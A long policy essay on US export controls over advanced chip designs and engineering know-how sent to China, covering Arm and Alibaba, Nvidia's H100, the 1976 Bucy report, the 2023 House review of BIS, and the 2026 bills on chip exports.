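In December 2022 the *Financial Times* reported that Arm would not offer Alibaba, the Chinese internet company, its fastest server cores, Neoverse V1 and V2. Arm had concluded that Britain and the United States would not approve the licences, according to Reuters' summary of the article, *U.S., UK export controls hit China's access to Arm's chip designs* (2022). The newspaper's sources connected the decision with technologies listed under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among governments on exports with both civilian and military uses. Entry 3E002, which covers powerful processor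 cores, fits that description. If that was the entry involved, the controls that mattered were probably separate from the AI-chip rule of two months earlier.

The next year, as it prepared to sell shares in New York, Arm itself told investors that it was unlikely to get a U.S. or British licence to send its fastest Neoverse processor to China, as Export Compliance Daily (2023) reported. Nothing in these accounts suggests that Arm applied and was refused. If it never applied, the government's licence records don't show the decision, and a count of refusals would miss one of the better-known cases in which controls kept a design out of China.

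Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, already had a line of Arm-based server processors called Yitian and a family of cores called XuanTie, which use the open RISC-V instruction set. In March 2026, Alibaba presented a new XuanTie core, the C950. The company claimed it was the "highest performing RISC-V CPU in the world" and more than three times as fast as the C920, according to Reuters' *Alibaba unveils next-gen chip for agentic AI*. The Swedish electronics magazine Elektroniktidningen points out in *Alibaba ska ha snabbaste Riscfemman igen* that the C950 is a core design, not a chip as many news sites had reported. The magazine expected chips containing it within a year or two.

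The C950 is an ambitious design. It can decode eight instructions per clock cycle and keep about 1,000 in progress at once, running them out of order where possible. Alibaba says it scores 70 on SPECint2006, an old test of general-purpose speed. Designing such a core takes considerable ability, which Alibaba didn't get from the Arm cores it was refused.

The 2022 refusal cannot have started Alibaba's work on RISC-V, because T-Head introduced its first XuanTie core in 2019. The refusal may have given Alibaba a reason to spend more on that work. In its announcement, Alibaba gave commercial reasons for choosing RISC-V, such as low fees and the freedom to customise the instructions. Separating the effect of the refusal from Alibaba's existing plan would require knowing how T-Head's budget changed after 2022.

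T-Head's AI chips are less closely tied to Arm, whose Neoverse cores are for general-purpose server processors. T-Head unveiled the Zhenwu V900 in September 2026, and TechNode's *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu V900 AI chip* (2026) reported that it was three times as fast as its predecessor. Zhang's *Chinese company unveils new-generation AI chip* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, reported that T-Head calls the architecture proprietary and plans mass production in the first quarter of 2027. These remain the company's claims until others can buy and test the chip.

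Arm kept sending designs to China. In its annual report for the year to March 2026, Arm said it had met Chinese demand with other cores that stay below the control thresholds, and that the restrictions had not materially affected its business. Its revenue from China rose 17% that year and made up about 18% of the total. Nearly all of that Chinese revenue came through Arm China, a separate company that sublicenses the designs to Chinese customers and that Arm does not control.

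Arm's contract bars Arm China from developing its own microprocessor cores. Arm can audit Arm China, but it has told investors that it cannot independently confirm how well Arm China protects the designs it holds, and that it had trouble enforcing its audit rights in the past. Arm says it believes it has resolved the underlying problems. Arm's experience is still a useful comparison for BIS, which would have to check a Chinese partner's compliance with licence conditions from further away and without a share of the revenue.

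Arm has also begun to sell finished processors in China. The first Chinese buyers of its new server processor, the AGI CPU, are Lenovo and ByteDance's cloud business (Caixin's *Arm Lands Lenovo, ByteDance Unit as First China Customers for AGI Chip*, 2026). If the chip contains a V-series core, these companies can buy the core inside a finished chip, even though Arm still needs licences to send them its design. Arm's chief executive, Rene Haas, told Reuters in June that the United States would find it harder to restrict such processors than AI chips, because "they would have to limit everything" (The Standard's *Arm Holdings CEO says US would have difficulty banning AI CPU chip*).

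### The H100 and the engineers

The H100 authorisation of September 2022 is the only one of these cases in which the U.S. government is known to have permitted a transfer that otherwise needed a licence. It is also the case with the least public information about what the recipients learned. Nvidia's filings and the press reports of that autumn identify no Chinese company that gained design knowledge from the authorisation. This is only weak evidence that none did, because most of the reports appeared within days of the authorisation, before anyone could have used the knowledge in a product.

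The timing of the work is better evidence, because the H100's design was essentially complete when Nvidia received permission. Engineers who test samples and correct faults can learn a lot about why a circuit fails, but they have less reason to ask why the architects chose it. Nvidia's staff in China may have learned much more in earlier years, but Nvidia needed no such permission then, so that learning would have little to do with the authorisation.

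Leaked design ideas are harder to trace than copied hardware. TechInsights could show that Huawei's processor contained a TSMC die because an analyst can physically match one die to another. A copied circuit block can also leave a recognisable pattern or reproduce a fault in the original. An idea about how to move data between processing units leaves no such trace, and a Chinese firm could have learned it from what Nvidia has published about its architectures or from the many Nvidia chips that Chinese companies own. An investigator would probably need emails, files or a witness to prove a leak.

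Engineers can also take what they know to another company. Zhang Jianzhong, who founded the Chinese AI chip designer Moore Threads in 2020, previously ran Nvidia's business in China, and the founders of another Chinese designer, MetaX, came from AMD. Such careers suggest that American companies trained some of the people who now compete with them, but they are much weaker evidence of technology transfer in the legal sense. Zhang's job was largely commercial, and much of what makes an engineer valuable, such as judgement about which problems to tackle first, would never meet the EAR's "required" test.

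To measure the effect of technology transfers, a researcher would have to follow engineers from American design offices in China to their next employers, perhaps through patents and published career histories, and compare those employers with similar firms that hired no such engineers. Even a clear difference would not prove that the hires caused it, because promising companies find it easier to attract experienced people. The researcher would also struggle to separate what engineers learned on a licensed project from what they learned in ten years of ordinary employment.

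Hygon's engineers were unusual because they worked beside AMD's staff without having to change jobs, in a company that AMD partly owned. When the collaboration ended in 2019, AMD's former partner had a trained team and a licence to keep using the designs.

### Which cases become public

These cases became public through a newspaper investigation, a prosecution, unnamed sources and warnings that companies had to give their shareholders. None became public through a BIS report on the outcome of a technology licence. AMD says it needed no licence. Cadence did not seek one, and apparently neither did Arm.

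The publicly known cases are also a skewed sample of all licences. Suppose BIS grants 200 technology licences and ten of them give a Chinese company a real gain in design ability. If half of those ten become public, but only one in a hundred of the others does, outsiders will hear of five harmful transfers and about two harmless ones. They might conclude that most licences cause harm, when only 5% do.

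Public cases can also understate the harm. If only one of the ten harmful transfers became public, the licensing system would look almost perfect. This may be the more likely error with knowledge, which is harder to trace than a die. Hygon had to tell investors how it had relied on AMD's technology because it held a formal licence and was selling shares. A private company whose engineers had learned something from a licensed test project would have no such duty, and it could present its next chip as entirely its own work.

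## Should companies be licensed to finish advanced chips with help from China?

The public cases can't settle whether BIS should license development work in China, so both sides rely on arguments about how engineers learn and what harm a refusal would do. Some of those arguments go back to the 1970s, when the Pentagon asked a task force how to control exports of technology to the Soviet bloc and China. J. Fred Bucy, an executive vice president of the chipmaker Texas Instruments, led the group, and its findings became known as the Bucy report.

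### The Bucy report

The Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976) concluded that control of design and manufacturing know-how was vital and that everything else was secondary. It called the release of know-how "an irreversible decision" because the recipient can build later advances on it. It urged the government to stop controlling most commercial products, so that officials would have time to examine the exports that taught a foreign country how to design or make something important.

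The task force ranked 17 ways of passing on technology by how well they worked. Turnkey factories, which the seller builds and hands over ready to run, came first, followed by licences with extensive teaching, joint ventures, and technical exchanges with ongoing contact. Sales of products without maintenance data came near the bottom, because the group thought engineers could rarely work out current design methods by taking a product apart. It admitted that the ranking was arbitrary, but its four subcommittees, on airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state devices, largely agreed on it.

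According to the task force, active teaching works better because the recipient asks for specific information, applies it, discovers something and returns with another question. This cycle usually continues for several years. Engineers work in much the same way when they search for a fault in a sample chip with its designers.

Congress took up the idea in the Export Administration Act of 1979, which told the Defense Department to list militarily critical technologies. The Act placed primary emphasis on the task force's three priorities, almost word for word: arrays of design and manufacturing know-how, "keystone" manufacturing equipment, and goods that came with sophisticated operating or maintenance know-how. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 has since replaced the 1979 law, but the EAR still control technology separately from goods. The 3A090 entry depends on computing speed, which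 also fits the task force's advice to judge a product by what it enables its user to do. However, BIS's January 2026 policy for chips like the H200 relies on certifications about customers, contrary to the task force's advice to distrust buyers' promises.

The solid-state subcommittee, whose members included Gordon Moore of Intel, regarded manufacturing know-how as uniquely central to the semiconductor industry. At the time, chip companies usually made the chips they designed. Nvidia leaves manufacturing to TSMC, so a licence for Nvidia to finish a chip in China would mainly concern design and testing. The report has less authority on those activities than its general language suggests.

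### The case for refusing

Opponents of development licences begin by claiming that development work teaches skills an engineer can reuse. The task force called co-development "highly effective" at transferring key technologies, though it did not include co-development among the 17 methods it ranked. It also warned that the name of an arrangement can mislead, because a licence may convey anything from a bare patent right to years of teaching. Development licences vary in the same way, so the strength of the opponents' claim depends on the work involved. The comparisons below are approximate because the task force did not consider these tasks.

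| Work with engineers in China | Nearest category from 1976 | What they could reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the architecture together | Co-development, highly effective | The reasons behind the main design choices |
| Finding faults in a sample with its designers | Technical exchange with ongoing contact, highly effective | How the blocks interact, and ways of diagnosing them |
| Laying out one block to a fixed specification | Engineering documents, less effective than joint work | The block itself and some layout technique |
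| Mounting chips on boards from instructions | "Point design" information, which conveys no rationale | Little about chip design |
| Buying finished chips | Product sale, near the bottom | Little about chip design, but computing power at once |

Fault-finding is the hardest case to judge because engineers work together as closely as in joint design, but the architecture is already fixed and they need to understand only the parts that fail. A company can also limit what a team learns by dividing the work. If a Shanghai team lays out the memory interface of a processor with eight clusters, it learns how that interface works but not why the architects chose eight clusters or how the clusters share data. This protection weakens if the same team receives a different block in each generation, because after four or five chips it may have seen most of the design.

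Some recipients also already know much of the technology. The task force advised the government to deny technology that would be a revolutionary advance for the receiving country, but said it could approve an evolutionary one. Huawei and Alibaba's T-Head already design AI accelerators, so an ordinary test method might bring China only a small gain, whereas a new way of connecting thousands of processing units might bring a large one. To apply this distinction to AI chips, BIS would need to know how good the best Chinese designs are, but Chinese firms publish performance claims more readily than designs. The task force also thought controls slowed the spread of technology most effectively in fast-changing fields, and AI chips are one such field.

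Opponents also argue that licence conditions cannot keep knowledge inside the project. The task force went further and said that the government should not use end-use statements or safeguards to control know-how at all, partly because a seller who has to report its own customer's violations has a conflict of interest. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS can better minimize risk of unauthorized releases to China report says* gives the opponents' view some support. It summarises a report which found that BIS had not minimised the risk of unauthorised releases of technology and software to China.

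A licence condition that forbids sharing a subject works if the company obeys it, because the engineers never receive the forbidden part. Most chip companies have commercial reasons to guard their best ideas, and those reasons may be stronger when the recipients are their own employees. But the task force found that this reluctance had failed as a safeguard in three of its four industries, because large cash payments or exclusive access to a market led some firms to sell what their competitors kept secret. AMD's licence fees from its Chinese joint venture were a payment of this kind, although AMD says it protected the technology.

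The argument continues that the knowledge eventually reaches Chinese competitors even if the engineers and their employer behave well. The Congressional Research Service (2021) wrote that China's technology policies often require joint ventures in which the Chinese side controls the technology and intellectual property. This is a strong reason to treat a joint venture differently from an American company's own office in Shanghai. But staff in that office can still resign and join a rival, as people have from Nvidia and AMD.

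Refusing a licence doesn't stop an American company's engineers in Shanghai from leaving, and it may encourage them to. If the company can no longer give them useful work, it will probably dismiss many of them, and the Chinese chip firms nearby would be natural employers. The engineers would no longer learn from the American company, but they would use what they already know elsewhere. BIS accepted a version of this reasoning in 2024 when it let existing foreign employees keep receiving gate-all-around technology, although that licence covers staff outside China. No published study measures which effect is larger for chip engineers.

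The last premise is that the harm exceeds the gain. A company profits from finishing its chip sooner, but the public bears most of the military risk, so a company may ask for a licence even when the country as a whole doesn't benefit. Comparing harm and gain at national scale is difficult, but a National Academy of Sciences panel considered the question in 1987. According to *NAS panel calls for reform of US export controls*, the panel estimated that the controls of that time cost at least $9 billion a year.

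On the other side, the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds* described Defense Department studies that the panel cited. The studies estimated that the Soviet military would save between $500 million and $1 billion a year if it could obtain the technology the controls denied it, and that the United States would have to spend $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion more on defence to match the gain. If the defence figure was also annual, the controls' cost and benefit were of similar size. These estimates covered the whole system of controls, including those on goods, and the Defense Department had a stake in the result. They give no reason to think that every refusal or every approval is worthwhile.

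### The case for allowing it

Supporters of development licences say that refusing them delays American products. Their main example is the H100, although the permission to continue developing that chip protected only the last stage of the work, when even a short interruption is expensive.

Whether a company could move that work depends on how much of it exists only in people's heads. The task force wrote that detailed manufacturing knowledge "is hard earned and hard learned", and either its airframe or its instrument subcommittee called a group's shared knowledge "corporate memory". Such know-how is difficult to steal, but a project that depends on it is also difficult to move. New engineers in Taiwan or California can read the fault reports in a day and still take months to learn which measurements to distrust.

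Moving work out of China can cost a company far more in delayed profit than in salaries. In a hypothetical case, a company replaces 60 test engineers in Shanghai, each of whom costs $150,000 a year, and pays both the old and new teams for six months. The overlap costs $4.5 million. If the move also delays by six weeks a chip that would earn $100 million a month in profit, $150 million of profit arrives late, and the company loses some of it for good if customers buy from a rival. A company that learns of the refusal two years earlier could build the team elsewhere from the start and avoid most of the delay.

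These figures give a rough test for a licence. If refusal would cost $150 million, and there is a 5% chance that the transfer gives a Chinese rival a serious gain, the licence is worthwhile as long as the harm from that gain would be below $3 billion ($150 million divided by 0.05). At a 20% chance, the limit falls to $750 million. Nobody has published good estimates of the probability or the harm, which is one reason people with the same facts about the H100 can disagree about the next chip.

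Nvidia's filings are better evidence that a company can move operations out of China than that the move is cheap, because Nvidia did not report the cost separately. Its autumn 2022 results also cannot show what an immediate stop would have cost, because it still had permission to continue.

Critics of the controls also say that licence refusals drive work and talent elsewhere. If a company moves its testing from Shanghai to Taiwan or Texas, U.S. officials may see that as a success. Limits on foreign engineers inside the United States would cause a more serious loss, which is why Nvidia has warned investors about possible changes to the deemed-export rules. The National Academies panel argued in 1987 that the West kept its lead through continued progress, which required an active and full exchange of technical information within the United States and among Western countries. That is a good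 argument for letting Dutch and Korean engineers work with American ones, but the panel did not extend it to the Soviet Union, and the argument gives limited support to a licence for a Chinese partner.

The same panel found that foreign customers were beginning to see the United States as an unreliable supplier, partly because it had tried to restrict oil and gas equipment against its allies' wishes. The 40-day stop on design software in 2025 may have had a similar effect in China. A refused development licence probably has less of this effect, because it concerns one project and the company that loses the work is usually American.

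The risk of Chinese retaliation is a stronger objection to broad rules than to refusing individual licences. China can retaliate, as its limits on rare-earth exports showed in 2025, but BIS does not normally publish licence decisions. If BIS refused to let one company send fault reports to Shanghai, the Chinese government might never hear of it, and would have little to gain from a public dispute over one test project.

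### Selling chips instead of sharing know-how

A finished chip gives its buyer computing power the day it is installed, but someone with only design know-how must first spend perhaps two years turning it into a chip and find a factory to make it.

Manufacturing may be harder than design for Chinese firms. Huawei had its own AI processor design when it obtained dies made by TSMC, which suggests that advanced manufacturing was scarcer in China than design ability. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports tighter controls, calls deep-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on wafers, the most controllable choke point in China's AI supply chain. If manufacturing is harder, help with design is worth less to a Chinese firm today than its place in the Bucy report suggests.

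What Chinese engineers learn from an American project could still be worth a great deal later. If a Chinese company can make a million AI processors a year, and something its engineers learned makes each one 20% faster, the improvement is equivalent to 200,000 extra processors a year. In about four and a half years, that would add as much computing power as a single sale of 880,000 processors of the original speed, which is about the number of AI chips BIS had approved for China by May 2026. If Chinese factories doubled their output, it would take half as long. The U.S. government can stop approving chip sales, but it could not take back what the engineers had learned.

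Selling chips may also keep Chinese customers dependent on the United States. A customer that has written its software for American chips has a reason to buy the next generation, and loses something if the supply stops. A Chinese designer that improves its own chip becomes less dependent, so this argument supports chip sales more than technology licences. But the evidence for it is weak. Lawfare notes that China both approved and limited imports of the chips the United States was willing to sell, and the Chinese government may restrict purchases because it does not want to depend on them.

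Product sales also transfer some know-how. The Bucy task force observed that having large computers in a country trained programmers and technicians, whose skills the country could redirect to military work. Chinese engineers who run thousands of American AI chips learn how to keep a large cluster working, which is useful even if it does not teach them to design a processor.

### The 2023 House report

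In December 2023 Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released a 61-page review of BIS. In its summary, *McCaul Releases 90-Day Review Report of Commerce Department's BIS* (2023), the committee accused the agency of enabling "a virtually unrestricted flow of American technology" to companies controlled by the Chinese Communist Party. The committee found that BIS approved nearly all licences for controlled technology to China, routinely ignored advice from the national security agencies, and too often put business first. Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *McCaul Report Calls for Export Control Reform* notes that the review drew extensively on the work of Stephen Coonen, a former Defense Department export control official.

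*Export control reforms sought by key lawmaker*, by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, cites the committee's figure that nearly 98% of the items on the Commerce Control List that went to China in 2020 went without a licence. This is weaker evidence of lax licensing than it sounds, because many listed items need no licence for China, so BIS had no application to refuse. For others, according to the Congressional Research Service, BIS had until recently waived the licence requirement for civilian buyers in sectors such as microelectronics. The figure also predates the 2022 controls on AI chips.

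It also does not show how much know-how reached China. The committee uses "technology" in the everyday sense, which includes machines and chips, and its summary does not separate licences for goods from licences for information. A high approval rate could reflect thousands of harmless shipments, and readers could not tell from it whether BIS had also approved a few joint design projects. It is fair to criticise BIS for reporting its work in a way that could hide such projects.

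The committee recommended that officials assume China will divert any militarily useful item to its armed forces, and that BIS adopt a policy of denial for everything controlled for national security reasons. This would change little for AI-chip technology, which already faces a presumption of denial, but it would change much more for older chip technology. The committee also wanted BIS to define "presumption of denial", or Congress to define it in law. A definition would help applicants for development licences, who now have to guess what could overcome the presumption.

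### Do the 2026 bills reach know-how?

By early December 2026, Congress was close to passing three bills on chip exports as part of the annual defence authorisation act. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrat expected to become House speaker, supported the provisions, while the Trump administration had commented on them without endorsing them. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the bills had changed little in the negotiations, and the last committee chairman whose approval they needed had since given it.

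The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) is the bill most relevant to unfinished chips. As introduced, it would require a licence to send advanced chips to any entity in China, including an American company's own laboratory there. It would cancel existing licences and require BIS to send Congress each proposed licence at least 30 days before approval. BIS would have to refuse every application for the most powerful chips, those with a TPP of 21,000 or more, and for many less powerful ones that first went on sale after January 1, 2026. BIS also could not issue a general licence, so it could not repeat the temporary authorisation that let foreign-owned factories in China test chips for customers elsewhere.

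These rules would apply to engineering samples, which are chips, but not to design files or fault reports. The bill covers an "integrated circuit, computer, or other product" under 3A090, 4A090 or "related" entries. A lawyer might point out that 3E001 is a related entry, but information is hard to describe as a product. A company could therefore keep its sample in California and ask BIS for permission to let engineers in Shanghai test it remotely. BIS would still presume denial, but under its own policy, which it could change without asking Congress.

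Senator Elizabeth Warren, one of the bill's sponsors, said in a statement from Senator Jim Banks's office (2026) that "we export our technology, and then China uses it, copies it". If the Bucy task force was right that engineers learn little about current design by dissecting products, the risk of copying is a better argument for controlling know-how than for controlling chips, and the bill as introduced does not address know-how. The sponsors' other main concern, computing power for military AI, does support controlling chips.

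Nvidia's position concerns chip sales more than development work. Eastland reports that Nvidia led lobbying in 2025 against an earlier Banks bill, which would have given American customers priority over Chinese ones. At a Senate hearing in December 2026, Banks reminded Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, that he had called that bill "detrimental" to the United States. Huang said he did not recall the comment, and he told the senators that the highest-end chips should go to American companies.

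The MATCH Act concerns chipmaking equipment, but it deals with know-how more directly. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) defines "servicing" to include training, remote technical assistance, process adjustments and the transfer of good maintenance practice. The bill would also restrict sending covered facilities any item, including technology, that is or can be subject to the EAR. Covered facilities include advanced chip factories in China and every facility Huawei owns, whether or not it makes chips. An American designer's office in Shanghai would not normally be covered.

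FDD Action argues that lithography machines need constant servicing by their makers' engineers, and that Huawei's existing machines could become obsolete within a few years without it. A supplier cannot take back know-how it has already shared, but it can stop servicing machines that a Chinese factory has not learned to maintain. According to Eastland, the negotiators nevertheless softened the bill's ban on servicing into a licence requirement, so BIS would have to decide which kinds of help to allow.

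ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* predicted that the bill would make American chip controls "almost immutable", because an agency can amend its own rules but not a statute. That phrase is too strong for the version introduced in the House, which would expire after five years, though that is still longer than most chip projects last.

The third bill, the Chip Security Act, would make the Commerce Department require a location tracker or some form of inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad, but a tracker cannot track the transfer of engineers' technical knowledge.

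### Time limits, divided work and published totals

BIS could license development work in China for a limited time, instead of refusing it all or approving whatever a company requests. A time limit would suit a company that already depends on a Chinese team, because refusal does the most harm when it interrupts a project near its end. BIS could let the team finish the current chip but not work on the next one, which would give the company a year or two to hire elsewhere. The engineers would keep what they had learned by the deadline but would not see the next chip's design. The company would have to believe that BIS would not extend the licence, or it would have little reason to move the work.

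BIS could also limit a licence by the age of the technology. The Bucy task force noted that the know-how supplied with complex products is usually dated, since it comes from when the products were developed. A rule that allowed technical help only for chips that had been on sale for, say, three years would let companies repair and support old products in China, but it would not help a company trying to finish a new chip.

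Dividing the work is the most useful option for new chips. BIS could allow board assembly and the layout of ordinary blocks in China, but require the architecture and the links between processing units to stay outside the country. The company would lose some efficiency, because the engineers who find a fault could not always see the part of the design that caused it. BIS would also have to review a team's past licences together. Otherwise, a company could pass on the whole design one block at a time. Dividing the work is easier to enforce in an American company's own office, where the employer controls the accounts, than in a joint venture where the Chinese side controls the technology.

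Public reporting would let Congress and outside researchers see what BIS approves, though it would not prevent a leak. AJOT's *Key Republican slams lax enforcement of China tech trade curbs* reports that McCaul wanted Congress to require regular reports from BIS on its licensing decisions. For technology, a useful report would give the number of applications and approvals for each country, the stage of the work, and whether the recipient was the applicant's own subsidiary, a joint venture or an independent firm. It could leave out companies' names and technical details, although BIS might have to combine several years of data if only a few firms applied.

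The Commerce Secretary can already approve the release of licensing information, so publishing these totals may not need a new law. If Congress wanted to see the applications themselves, it could add 3E001 technology to the notification clause of the AI OVERWATCH Act. That clause covers the quantity of chips in each proposed licence, so for technology Congress would have to require a description of what the engineers in China would learn instead.
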